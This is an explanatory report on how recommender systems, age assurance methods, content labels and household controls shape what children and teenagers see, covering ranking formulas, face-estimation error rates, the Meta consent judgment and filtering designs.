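# Who sets the boundaries when recommender systems serve children and households

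## What does a recommender system do, and who can set limits on it?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will watch, click or like. Recommenders fill the opening screens of video, music and social media services, and similar software suggests what to type into a search box. Unlike search, they don't require the user to ask for anything, which matters a good deal for young children. Ungruh and Pera (2024), in *Ah, that's the great puzzle*, point out that YouTube Kids restricts search as a standard option, which leaves recommendations as the main way a child finds a video there. Yet engineers design most recommenders for adults.

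In an example household, a parent lives with a 14-year-old who has an Instagram account and a 6-year-old who has no social media account but watches YouTube on the television all three share. Half of UK children aged 4 to 15 now watch YouTube on a TV set each week, up from 38% in 2022, according to figures from the country's television measurement body that Meier reported in *UK Broadcasters Attract “Sizeable Audiences on YouTube” Says Barb* (2026). YouTube is the first place the youngest viewers go after switching on the set, according to *Tuning into YouTube* (2025) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

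### From request to feed

When the 14-year-old opens Explore, Instagram's page of suggested photos and videos, some of the work is already done. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence common to most large services. It begins with moderation, which removes items that break the platform's rules before any user asks for a page.

Next the system gathers up to 1,500 candidate items, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*. They come from accounts the teenager has engaged with and from material similar to what the teenager engaged with before. A fast model then compares numerical summaries of the user and each item, and keeps the 100 closest matches. Only those 100 go on to a slower, more careful model.

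That model does the ranking: it gives each candidate a score and sorts by it. The score is typically a weighted sum of predicted reactions, plus other signals:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(save) + … + other signals

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will react to this item in a particular way, and each w is the weight given to that reaction. Suppose a dance video has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a save, while a history clip has 6% and 5%. If a save counts twice as much as a like, the history clip scores higher, 0.16 to 0.14. If the two count equally, the dance video scores higher, 0.12 to 0.11, even though the teenager and the videos are the same. Meta lists about three dozen predictions for Explore, including whether the user will follow the author, watch more than 95% of a video, stop watching within three seconds or tap "Not Interested". It doesn't publish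 the weights with them, so outsiders can't tell from the list which predictions count most.

Other services work similarly. When X released its ranking code in January 2026, the trade publication PPC Land reported that the system orders everything by predicted probabilities of engagement. Engagement means measured use, such as watch time, clicks and return visits. Recommender systems can also use other factors. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, for example, includes a language model's rating of how informative a post is, based on the post itself.

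After scoring, the system re-ranks the top items by comparing them with one another, for instance to stop one topic from filling the page. An operator can also use this step to move unsuitable items down. The app then displays the result. The display format matters because a grid plays nothing until the user taps an item, while an autoplaying feed starts without a tap.

Finally, the system learns quickly from the user's response. TikTok's feed often narrows to a user's interests within 200 recommendations, according to research reviewed in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). The paper also reports that the median user watches about 90 videos a day, so 200 recommendations take a little over two days.

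The loop has an extra weakness on the family's television, because the software responds to an account and cannot reliably detect who is watching. Google's *Watch YouTube Kids on your TV* explains that the YouTube app may open on a "Who's Watching?" screen or already signed in to somebody's account. If nobody switches accounts, the 6-year-old gets recommendations meant for a parent or sibling, and an hour of cartoons goes into that person's history.

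### What clicks and watch time leave out

Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behavior that occurs in normal use and that somebody thinks correlates with value to the user or another party. The definition doesn't specify how strong the correlation is. Companies rely on behavioral data because they have many orders of magnitude more of it than they could collect by asking users.

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that watch time depends on a video's length as well as on how much the viewer likes it, and that direct surveys can reveal interest that watch time, likes and shares all miss. Engineers can correct for the error that length introduces. For example, one of Meta's predictions for Explore compares a viewer only with people who watched reels of the same duration.

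Even with perfect measurement, a recommender system could mistake consumption for enthusiasm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this error with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl and the host refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next with probability *p*, without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, items are worth *v* on average; afterwards they are worth nothing. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

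On these assumptions the user wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and consumes another *p*/(1 − *p*) on impulse, so the expected net value of a visit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

When *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, a visit by a user with no impulsive self lasts 10 items and is worth 5. If *p* is 0.5, the visit lasts 11 items and is worth 4. If *p* is 0.8, it lasts 14 items and is worth 1, so engagement is 40% higher than with no impulsive self but the benefit is 80% lower. If *p* is 0.9, it would last 19 items and be worth −4, and a user who could foresee this would quit the service. Raising *q* also lengthens visits, but it makes the user better off. A company that looks only at visit lengths cannot tell the two cases apart, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that this problem arises even if the company cares only about its users' welfare.

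There is evidence that this theoretical gap is real. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults found feeds built on their stated preferences more satisfying. Both results concern news and politics, so they may not apply to a 6-year-old's cartoons.

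The problem may be worse for children, because the user's last protection in the model is a reflective self that foresees a bad evening and stays away. *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* (Garg, Siriudomsait and Chidiac, 2026) summarizes research in which brain regions that handle reward mature at around ages 10 to 15, while the networks that regulate them keep developing into the mid-20s. If that pattern carries over to feeds, a 14-year-old's clicks reflect their considered wishes less accurately than a parent's clicks do. The paper does not test this inference, since it synthesizes brain research and does not measure the gap between clicks and wishes at different ages.

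Teenagers describe such a gap. For *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19 about screenshots of their own TikTok and Instagram recommendations. Participants said they lingered on posts out of curiosity, worry or disagreement and then got more of the same. Many had tried the "not interested" button and found it slow and inconsistent. Interviews cannot establish how the software used a given pause, but they are decent evidence of what the teenagers wanted from it.

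Recommender datasets also contain less data about children than about adults. Ungruh notes in *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?* (2025) that MovieLens-1M, a film-rating dataset that researchers use heavily, includes only 222 users under 18. Ungruh's analysis of a music dataset still found that children mostly received songs that matched their tastes. However, a system can recommend items that a child likes but that are unsuitable for the child.

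The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. YouTube surveys viewers about past recommendations, and companies commonly train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Under the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), platforms should favor "explicit user-provided signals", such as chosen topics and requests to see less of something, over "implicit engagement-based signals", such as viewing time. Surveys also have faults, because wording affects the answers and people tend to give respectable ones. A 6-year-old won't fill one in, so someone else has to speak for the child.

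### Who has a stake

The 14-year-old knows what the feed was supposed to be for, and wants some privacy and a part in friends' conversations. Participants in the study by Winstone and colleagues said they lost their place in those conversations when they left a platform. The 6-year-old wants the next episode and cannot judge whether it is suitable. Siblings have a stake because they share a screen, and a setting that suits one is too loose or too strict for the other.

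Parents know things that no log contains, such as which child has nightmares, but they see little of what a teenager's feed shows. They also disagree with each other about social media. In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 40% of parents of 8- to 17-year-olds thought the benefits of social media outweighed the risks, and 38% disagreed.

The platform company has a detailed record of the user's behavior but often only an estimate of their age. It needs revenue from advertising or subscriptions, though Stray and colleagues caution that higher engagement does not translate directly into revenue and that a subscription service depends on keeping its customers. Content makers want an audience, and they know what they made and can see which versions do well. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds another party, the people an item is about. A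 14-year-old who appears in a classmate's video would be one of them.

Ratings bodies assess an item without knowing the child who will see it. Ungruh and Pera observe that film and television ratings focus on violence, sex, drugs and bad language and can miss stereotypes or misinformation, and that human reviewers cannot keep up with a catalog that users upload. The state aims to keep children safe and must also respect rights, including children's own. It does not see what happens at home or what the system recommends to each child, but it can compel a company to act, which a parent cannot.

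### Four kinds of limit

Any of these parties may try to restrict what the recommender does, and the restrictions fall into four kinds.

The oldest kind of limit governs which items may appear. YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) describes a separate app with a curated library for children up to 12. Older children can have supervised accounts, which are linked to a parent's account. The parent picks one of three content settings and can block individual videos or channels. The strictest version is an allowlist, which lets only approved items or channels play. Limits of this kind depend on knowing the child's age and on audience labels, which show the ages an item suits.

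Other limits govern how the system chooses among the remaining items. Instagram offers a non-personalized feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. The Commission's guidelines ask platforms to let minors reset their recommendations completely. YouTube says its system intervenes when a viewer gets video after video on certain sensitive themes, such as comparing bodies, even though any one of those videos might be acceptable.

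The third thing people can control is time. YouTube lets parents cap how long their children scroll each day through Shorts, its feed of short videos. Setting the cap to zero turns the feed off, which makes the time limit a limit on content. Bedtime reminders and the option to turn off autoplay are also time controls.

The last kind determines who can see the child's activity. Making uploads private by default prevents strangers from seeing them. Linked accounts let a parent see what the child does, and the 14-year-old may object to that more than to any filter.

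All of these limits attach to an account or profile, so shared screens need an additional control. YouTube offers a four-digit parent code, described in 9to5Google's *YouTube apps on TV rolling out ‘parent code’ to limit access* (2024). With the code switched on, the 6-year-old cannot watch signed out or open the accounts of older household members. According to Google's instructions, if a child has both a supervised account and a YouTube Kids profile, selecting that child on the television opens the supervised account, which a parent might not expect.

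### From the box office to the automatic setting

Age limits on entertainment began with ratings for individual works. In 1912 the British film industry set up a board to classify films, and in 1968 the American industry introduced its present system of age ratings. A rating covered a whole film and applied to every child of a given age, and cinema staff enforced it at the door.

In 1996 the US Congress required manufacturers to build a blocking device, the V-chip, into new television sets. The chip is off by default. Once a parent turns it on and chooses a rating level, it reads the rating sent with each program and blocks anything above that level.

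Services with user-uploaded video then dropped the rating as well, because nobody had watched most of the catalog in advance. YouTube Kids, which launched in 2015, relied largely on software to select its videos. Meanwhile, device makers moved parental controls into profiles. Altayyar's *Tune in at any age with Google TV kids profiles* (2022) describes profiles that let parents choose a child's apps, set a maximum content rating, manage screen time and add titles to a watchlist.

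Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced in September 2024, reversed the V-chip's arrangement by automatically placing users the company believes to be under 18 in stricter settings. These settings are defaults, so they apply until someone changes them. That matters a lot because most people never change a default, as the Commission's guidelines note. Governments have since gone further. Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025, and in August 2026 Meta and US state attorneys general agreed to a court-enforced settlement, the Meta consent judgment, on how Instagram and Facebook treat users under 18.

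## How does a platform judge who is a child and what suits one?

Automatic settings for teenagers depend on the company correctly judging which accounts belong to teenagers and which recommendations are suitable for them. An error in either judgment can make the settings fail. Instagram might label a video correctly but show it to a 14-year-old it takes for an adult, or it might know the child's age but mislabel the video.

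### Ways to establish a user's age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band. The simplest is to ask for a birthday, as Meta previously did at sign-up, according to an analysis of the consent judgment by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2026). Asking costs almost nothing and requires little personal data, but a child can enter a false birthday.

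The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* lists three kinds of alternative: verification, estimation and inference. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors.

Verification compares the user with a record that contains a date of birth, such as a passport. It is the most precise method for people who have such a document, but many teenagers don't, or their parents keep it. Verification also creates a store of sensitive data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, a breach at a vendor working for the chat service Discord may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the vendor had used to review appeals about age.

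Age estimation infers a user's age from their face, voice or hand movements. Usually, the user takes a selfie, a model trained on faces of known age analyzes features such as skin texture and bone structure, and the service receives an estimated age or a yes-or-no answer. Most vendors in the Australian trial then delete the image.

A company can also infer a user's age from data it already has. A user who is always offline during school hours is probably of school age, as Fortune (2026) explains. Meta's software also examines posted photos for cues such as height. If Meta removes an account because it judges the user to be under 13, it will check the ages of that user's friends, according to PBS's *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder to know which*. Users don't have to do anything for inference to work, but the company has to keep analyzing everyone's behavior, including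 that of adults.

A platform can also use age information from another company. Under the judgment, Meta must consider age signals from Apple's and Google's operating systems and app stores. If a parent entered the right birthday when setting up a child's phone, every app on it could receive the right age band without asking for a selfie or a passport. But if the parent set up the family tablet in their own name, every app would receive the parent's age band, even when a child was using it.

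None of these methods solves the problem of a shared television, because a check at sign-up establishes who opened the account, not who is watching.

### How often face estimates are wrong

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) has some of the most useful public figures, because the Australian testers recruited most subjects in schools and recorded their true ages. The table shows how many people of each age the software judged to be at least 13, or at least 16, when the service applied no safety margin.

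| True age | Passed as 13 or over | Passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

A plain 16+ gate would probably admit the example 14-year-old and would wrongly refuse 14% of 16-year-olds. These figures somewhat overstate the technology's accuracy, since the 16+ results cover six providers and leave out two that performed consistently badly.

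The systems also seem to have overestimated younger teenagers' ages more often than they underestimated them. Of the 15-year-olds, 73% passed as 16, but fewer than half would have passed if the software had guessed too high and too low equally often. According to the trial's commentary, the systems reliably rejected 11- and 12-year-olds at the 13+ gate, but its data show that 47% of the 11-year-olds and 63% of the 12-year-olds passed.

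The standard remedy is a buffer. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks 21 or over, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and send everyone else to a second check. On the trial's averages, a service for people 16 and over would have to require an estimated age of 19 or 20 to bring wrongful passes close to zero. That would send many 16- and 17-year-olds to the second check, which often means an identity document. A buffer therefore suits a shop selling alcohol to adults better than a social network deciding between a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old.

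The average error that vendors like to advertise for age estimation is a poor guide to any of this. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports continuing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. By August 2025 the tests covered 33 algorithms that estimate age from faces, run on official photographs such as visa pictures and mugshots. For people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithm on each set of photos was wrong by an average of 1.9 to 2.6 years, depending on the set.

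The testers also measured how often each algorithm judged a 17-year-old to be 25 or older, a mistake that would let the child through even with a seven-year buffer. The rate ranged from 1.9% for the best algorithm to 52% for the worst. One algorithm with a very low average error made this mistake for 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with about 2% of boys born there and 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe. This is an unusual kind of unfairness, because the girls who pass the check too easily lose its protection.

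Biometric age estimation is improving. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* describes a February 2026 round in which a new algorithm achieved the lowest average error yet for South Asian women, 2.5 years. But that error is still most of the three-year gap between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old.

### What the Meta consent judgment requires

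The judgment gives Meta a year to apply at least one age assurance method to every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states. It also limits the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta wrongly treats as 18 or over. Methods Meta licenses from vendors have to meet the strictest limits within the first year, while methods it develops itself get looser ones. The last column shows how many minors could be wrongly treated as adults if there were 100,000 users in each age band.

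| Method and deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 | Minors treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, within one year | 3% | 10% | 13,000 |
| Meta's own, within one year | 7% | 14% | 21,000 |
| Meta's own, within two years | 5% | 10% | 15,000 |

The Australian pass rates aren't directly comparable with these ceilings, though they look far worse. The judgment's age threshold is 18, and software can tell a 14-year-old from an 18-year-old much more easily than from a 16-year-old.

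Suppose the same service has 1.8 million adult users and misjudges 2% of them, a rate assumed here for illustration. It would treat 36,000 adults as teenagers. If commercial methods performed at their upper limits, the service would correctly identify 187,000 of the 200,000 minors, so about one in six people in the teenage group would be an adult.

The judgment doesn't limit how often Meta can mistake adults for minors, as EFF points out. That affects Meta's incentives, because it can let fewer minors through by requiring a higher estimated age before it accepts anyone as an adult, but doing so misclassifies more young-looking adults. Those adults have a right to appeal and to receive a timely decision with a reason. Until an appeal succeeds, their accounts have a teenager's restrictions, and proving their age may mean handing over a document they would rather keep private.

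Some legislators may think it right to limit only how often platforms mistake children for adults, since a wrongly restricted adult can appeal and a wrongly unrestricted 13-year-old is unlikely to complain. That is a reasonable argument for a looser limit on how often platforms mistake adults for children, but a weaker argument for having no limit at all.

The ceilings exclude "method circumvention", so a teenager who fools the check doesn't add to the official error rate. The judgment separately requires Meta to limit repeated attempts and watch for adult accounts that behave like teenagers' accounts. Users whom Meta flags must take another check or accept teenage settings. An accredited outside body must test each method every year.

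New York's rule, which takes effect in January 2027, sets different limits. According to ComplexDiscovery, its ceilings rise through five age bands, from 0.1% for children aged 7 and under to 15% at 17. The rule also applies the same percentages a second time with inconclusive results included, and requires systems to detect 98% of circumvention attempts. Each regime leaves out different hard cases, so a lower percentage doesn't necessarily make a rule stricter.

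Utah's law sets a simpler standard, though a court has blocked it for now. It would require an overall accuracy of 95%, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A single overall figure can hide a high error rate for children. In the example above, a system that judged every adult correctly could treat half of the 200,000 minors as adults and still classify 95% of the two million users correctly.

### Who labels the item

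Once a platform has settled on a user's age, it needs to determine which items suit that age. Platforms have traditionally used audience labels, which come from four kinds of people or systems.

Ratings boards employ people to watch each work in full. The British Board of Film Classification uses trained examiners who apply published guidelines, and the main American film board consists of parents. These labels are consistent and open to appeal, but slow to produce. YouTube has long reported uploads of more than 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching all of it once, in eight-hour shifts, would take 90,000 examiners working every day of the year.

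Makers can label their own work much faster. US television networks rate their own programs, and V-chips read those ratings. Since January 2020, YouTube has required uploaders to declare whether a video is "made for kids". That label exists mainly because US privacy law restricts the data a company may collect from children under 13. It identifies the intended audience but doesn't certify that the video is good for them. Makers also have some reason not to use the label, because YouTube turns off personalized advertising on "made for kids" videos, which reduces what they earn.

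Platform classifiers, which are models that predict a label from an item's pictures, sound and text, can check every item. But unsuitable items are usually a small share of the total, so many of the items a classifier blocks can be harmless. If 1% of a million videos are unsuitable, and a classifier mislabels 5% of the unsuitable videos and 5% of the harmless ones, it would block 9,500 unsuitable videos and miss 500. It would also block 49,500 harmless ones, which is more than four out of five of the videos it blocks. A company can tune the classifier to block fewer videos, but it would then miss more unsuitable ones.

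Platforms wrongly restrict some kinds of harmless material more than others. EFF says Meta has applied its nudity rules inconsistently to material including posts about breast cancer awareness, ovulation and testicular self-examination, and argues that Meta has treated gay and lesbian content more harshly than comparable straight content. EFF campaigns against this sort of restriction, so it lists failures and gives no error rate. Still, such failures directly affect a 14-year-old looking for information about their own body.

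Parents can label items to suit a particular child, such as a 6-year-old who is afraid of dogs, but they can label only a few, usually after the child has seen them. Pooling labels from many people helps to some extent. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, publishes age recommendations from its own reviewers alongside those of parents and children, but mostly for well-known films, shows, games and apps.

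In practice, services combine these sources. Netflix staff tag what a title contains, and software designed with the British board converts the tags into a British rating. This works fairly well for a catalog of thousands of professional titles, because a person can watch each one. A service with billions of uploads also has to use software to identify what most of them contain.

### Why film ratings fit short videos badly

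A film rating takes account of context. *The King's Speech*, a 2010 drama about King George VI's stammer, contains a burst of strong swearing. The British board lowered its rating from 15 to 12A on appeal, partly because the swearing occurs in speech therapy. If someone uploads only those twenty seconds, the clip lacks the context that helped justify the lower rating. A caption, soundtrack or comments can also give a clip a meaning its source never had.

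In October 2025, Meta announced that the American PG-13 rating would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. The Motion Picture Association, the trade body behind that rating, objected to the comparison. A board of parents assigns its ratings, while Meta relies largely on software. The association was defending a trademark, but its objection had merit, because two systems can describe a standard in the same words and still differ greatly in the material they apply it to and the care they take.

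A video's surface features can be a badly misleading guide to whether it suits small children. In 2017 journalists and parents drew attention to YouTube videos that showed familiar cartoon characters in violent or sexual scenes. Papadamou and colleagues (2020), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, labeled several thousand videos by hand and trained a classifier to recognize inappropriate ones aimed at toddlers. They then simulated a child who starts with a result from an innocent search, such as one for Peppa Pig, and keeps clicking on recommendations. The child had a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks.

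The risk adds up with repeated viewing. If a toddler made ten clicks a day, with an independent 3.5% risk each day, the chance of encountering at least one such video within 30 days would be about 66%. This estimate is rough, because the classifier was right only 84.3% of the time and children don't choose videos at random. YouTube has also since changed its recommender and its rules for children's videos, so the figure doesn't measure what a child would encounter today.

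In October 2025 Reuters reported on internal research in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined what Instagram showed them. Meta's existing screening tools, built to find posts that broke its rules, missed 98.5% of the material that the researchers considered sensitive and possibly unsuitable for teenagers. This means that a system for enforcing general rules cannot also determine which audiences a post suits, though the tools weren't necessarily broken, since they weren't designed for that task.

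### Whose norms a label carries

Even careful labels reflect the judgment of particular people in a particular country, so two labels for the same film can differ without either being a mistake. *The King's Speech* received an R in the United States, where the film board normally gives that rating to any film that uses the strongest sexual swear words more than once. A 14-year-old could see it alone in a British cinema but needed a parent or guardian in an American one.

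America is sometimes the more lenient country. *The Dark Knight*, a violent Batman film from 2008, received a PG-13 there, which let a 14-year-old in alone. Germany rated it 16, so a cinema had to turn the same child away even with a parent. The American board was more worried about language, and the German one about violence.

Video game and app stores handle such differences openly by separating the description of content from the judgment about whom it suits. Through the International Age Rating Coalition, a developer answers one questionnaire about what a product contains, and the system issues ratings for different regions according to their own standards. Social platforms tend to merge the two steps and treat a video as either suitable or unsuitable for teenagers. The consent judgment ties its general description of unsuitable content to the views of US parents, youth experts and teenagers,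 which leaves open how far those groups agree.

Separating description from judgment would also help within a country. Neighboring families may disagree about swearing and guns. A label such as "15" doesn't show which of the two led to the rating, whereas "strong language, no violence" lets each family apply its own rule. However, detailed labels take more work to produce and more attention to use, and a tired parent may prefer a single number.

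### When every item is mild

All these labels describe one item at a time, and a feed can be a problem even if every label on it is right. Suppose a platform scores videos from 0 to 10 for their focus on weight and appearance, and withholds anything above 6 from teenagers. A workout video that scores 4 rightly passes, but so does a feed with 60 such videos in a day, because none of them scores above 6.

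A film rating rarely has to account for differences in what each viewer sees. The film ends after two hours, and the examiner has seen the same scenes in the same order as everyone in the cinema. A feed is ordered for a single user, and no examiner has watched it. It may also show more of a subject to a worried teenager who lingers on it than to a contented one.

The research Reuters described contains evidence of such a difference. The researchers classed some material, such as posts that judged body types, as close to eating-disorder content. This material made up 10.5% of what teenagers saw if they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of what the other teenagers saw.

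The comparison doesn't establish whether the posts made some teenagers feel worse, teenagers who already felt bad lingered on them, or both. The direction matters less for setting limits than it might seem, because in either case the teenagers who least needed more of this material were getting the most.

To catch a pattern like this, a platform has to consider the user's recent history as well as the next item. It could, for instance, count how many of the last 100 recommendations concerned body shape and lower the score of further posts on that theme once the count passed a limit. Somebody has to choose the themes and the limit, and little evidence supports any particular number. Ten posts about dieting may be too many for one 14-year-old but harmless to another who is writing a school project on nutrition.

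Only the platform has the viewing history needed to count how many frightening videos a child has watched, and on a family's television that history may combine three people. If it includes nine frightening videos, a 6-year-old in the household could have watched all of them or none.

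## How are age limits and household rules built into a ranking?

Once a platform has an age for the user and a label or risk estimate for each item, its engineers must decide how the ranking uses them. They can offer only items that somebody has approved, remove unsuitable items before ranking, lower the scores of risky items, set a maximum risk, or give up personalized ranking. Each design lets some unsuitable items through, and all are harder to apply on a television that three people share.

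### Rankings with no age limit

*Recommended Selves* (2026), borrowing from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reduces most social media rankings to one question: how did similar users engage with similar posts? The question doesn't take age into account, so a ranking based on an accurate answer can still recommend an adult film to a 14-year-old.

*When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026), by a group centered on Delft University of Technology, measured how often this happens using two public datasets. The film dataset MovieLens-1M has 222 users under 18. The other dataset, from MyAnimeList, a website where people log the Japanese animation they have watched, has about 6,500 users aged 13 to 17. The researchers trained eight standard algorithms on titles that users had rated well, then had each produce 25 recommendations per user. One algorithm listed the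 most popular titles, and the other seven personalized their lists. None took account of a user's age or a title's audience label.

The researchers then counted the recommended titles with high-maturity labels, meaning an R, which both datasets define as 17 and over, or anything stricter. Such titles made up 42% to 45% of children's film recommendations and 32% to 48% of their animation recommendations, with younger teenagers nearer the lower figure. The animation range somewhat overstates the problem because it includes 17-year-olds, for whom an R is acceptable. But 16-year-olds typically got 11 titles out of 25 that were labelled for older viewers.

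The film figure is close to the share of high-maturity titles in the catalog, about 44%, so picking films at random would have done roughly as badly. High-maturity titles made up 38% of children's own choices, and the algorithms moved children toward what everyone else was watching.

Children's earlier viewing doesn't fully explain why recommenders show them high-maturity titles. On MyAnimeList, 174 users aged 17 or under had no such titles in their histories. An algorithm that recommends what users with similar histories liked still gave each of them at least one. R-rated titles made up 26% of their recommendations, compared with 35% for other children. A plausible reason is that a 14-year-old's closest match in taste may be 20 years old, so the algorithm recommends some of what the 20-year-old watches.

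The usual accuracy test did not reveal these problems. Researchers hold back some titles that a user liked and check whether the algorithm ranks them near the top. By that measure, the algorithms served children reasonably well.

The experiment measures how simple algorithms rank old films without an age rule. Commercial services usually add filters, so it can't establish what Netflix or YouTube recommends to a teenager today.

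### When adults supply most of the data

If adult taste is the problem, a company could train its recommender on children's data alone. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, tried this with records from the music service Last.fm. Users aged 12 to 16 produced only 7% of the plays, and most of the rest came from users aged 17 to 29. Children's tastes only partly matched those of users overall, with 46% of the 50 most popular songs also appearing in the children's top 50.

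The children did not get worse recommendations. One common algorithm, iALS, represents each user and song as a list of numbers and looks for close matches. It was more accurate for children than for the young adults who dominated the data. The researchers attribute this to children listening more to songs that are popular with everybody, which algorithms tend to recommend.

Training only on children's data had mixed effects. A chart of the most popular songs became over 80% more accurate because it now listed children's favorites. iALS was about as accurate as before and matched the children's mix of genres slightly better. An algorithm that follows links between users who have played the same songs lost more than 80% of its accuracy.

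The result for music does not fully carry over to films and books. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, repeated the work with films, books and a second music dataset. Children again did well in music. For films, the iALS algorithm was about 9% less accurate for children than for adults aged 18 to 49. For books, accuracy was similar, but the mix of genres recommended fitted children worse than it fitted any other group. Children in the film and book data chose less popular titles than those adults did, so an algorithm's tendency to recommend popular titles hurt them more.

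Here, too, training only on children's data mostly made personalized recommendations worse. On the accuracy measure, iALS fell from 0.106 to 0.034 for books and from 0.292 to 0.197 for films. But the children's data came from just 266 readers and 218 film viewers, and the researchers acknowledge that the drop may reflect a shortage of data more than anything distinctive about children's taste. A company with millions of young users might get a different result.

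It is also hard to predict how such a system would work over several years. Ungruh, Bellogin and Pera (2025) point out in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* that simulations of recommender systems typically assume stable preferences, whereas children's preferences change as they grow up.

Even if recommendation algorithms matched a child's taste perfectly, they would not enforce an age limit. Heijne, Ungruh and Pera (2026) analyzed the lyrics of about 30,000 songs in *Blurred Lines* and found that inappropriate lyrics were highly prevalent in music that children commonly hear. Yet these algorithms served children best in music. Engineers therefore need a separate rule for suitability, however good their data about children becomes.

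### Allowlists and filters

With an allowlist, the strictest such rule, a poor ranking can do little harm. If the parent in the example household approves 40 programs for the 6-year-old, the ranking can at worst put those 40 in an unhelpful order.

A parent who approves a channel with 300 videos has probably watched only a handful of them, and the approval also covers whatever the channel uploads later. Approving videos one at a time avoids this but takes far more time. A child will also finish the forty programs, get bored and ask for something else. An allowlist hardly works at all for the 14-year-old, because much of what a teenager wants to see was posted that morning by people the parent has never heard of.

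A filter allows any item to appear unless a rule removes it. Engineers usually apply the filter before the ranking, and this order affects how many suitable items the user sees. In the MyAnimeList experiment, removing unsuitable titles from a 16-year-old's finished list of 25 would have left 14. Removing them before the ranking would have let the algorithm fill all 25 places with suitable titles.

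Filters can also enforce a family's own rules. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) adds content warnings to data on films and fan fiction. With labels like these, a household could exclude a single upsetting subject without changing the age limit. A ranking built on engagement can't be relied on to filter out such subjects, since only five of the ten most common warnings in the fan fiction data were associated with lower popularity.

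A filter's main weakness is that it makes a yes-or-no decision. If a labeling error lets an unsuitable video through, the video is ranked like any other and may come first if it is engaging enough. The filter also needs the viewer's correct age, and *When Preference Is Not Enough* warns that filtering alone is likely to fail when that information is missing or unreliable.

Age limits can also have exceptions. *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, includes a rule for recommending films to teenagers: an R-rated title counts as inappropriate unless the assistant explains why it is acceptable despite the rating. This sensibly allows for a serious war film, but it replaces a label that anyone can look up with a judgment about whether the explanation is good enough.

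A filter covers only the features where engineers install it, so a filter on the feed doesn't affect suggested searches, which can lead a child to the same material. Better Internet for Kids' *Recommender systems and search features*, part of a European Union toolkit, separately asks platforms to block unsafe words and hashtags in search.

### Putting a price on risk

Instead of removing a doubtful item, engineers can lower its score:

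score = e − λr

Here *e* is the item's predicted engagement, *r* is the estimated chance that it is unsuitable for this user, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight that risk gets. Suppose three videos are candidates for the top place in the 14-year-old's feed.

| Video | *e* | *r* | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 | Passes a limit of *r* ≤ 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |
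| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| C | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.48 | Yes |

A ranks first if λ is below 1.2, despite its 30% chance of being unsuitable. B ranks first if λ is between 1.2 and 2.5, and C ranks first if λ is higher.

λ works as a price. At λ = 2, showing one video that is certainly unsuitable costs as much as two certain engagements are worth. A video that is 10 percentage points riskier than its rival can still win if its predicted engagement is more than 20 points higher.

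A penalty has the advantage of using all the information in the risk estimate. A filter with a 10% cutoff would treat B and C alike, although B is five times as risky. *Multi-Perspective Learning to Rank to Support Children's Information Seeking in the Classroom* applies a related idea to web searches by children aged 6 to 11. Its model balances risk against reward when reordering a search engine's results, and favors pages that are educational, appropriate and readable.

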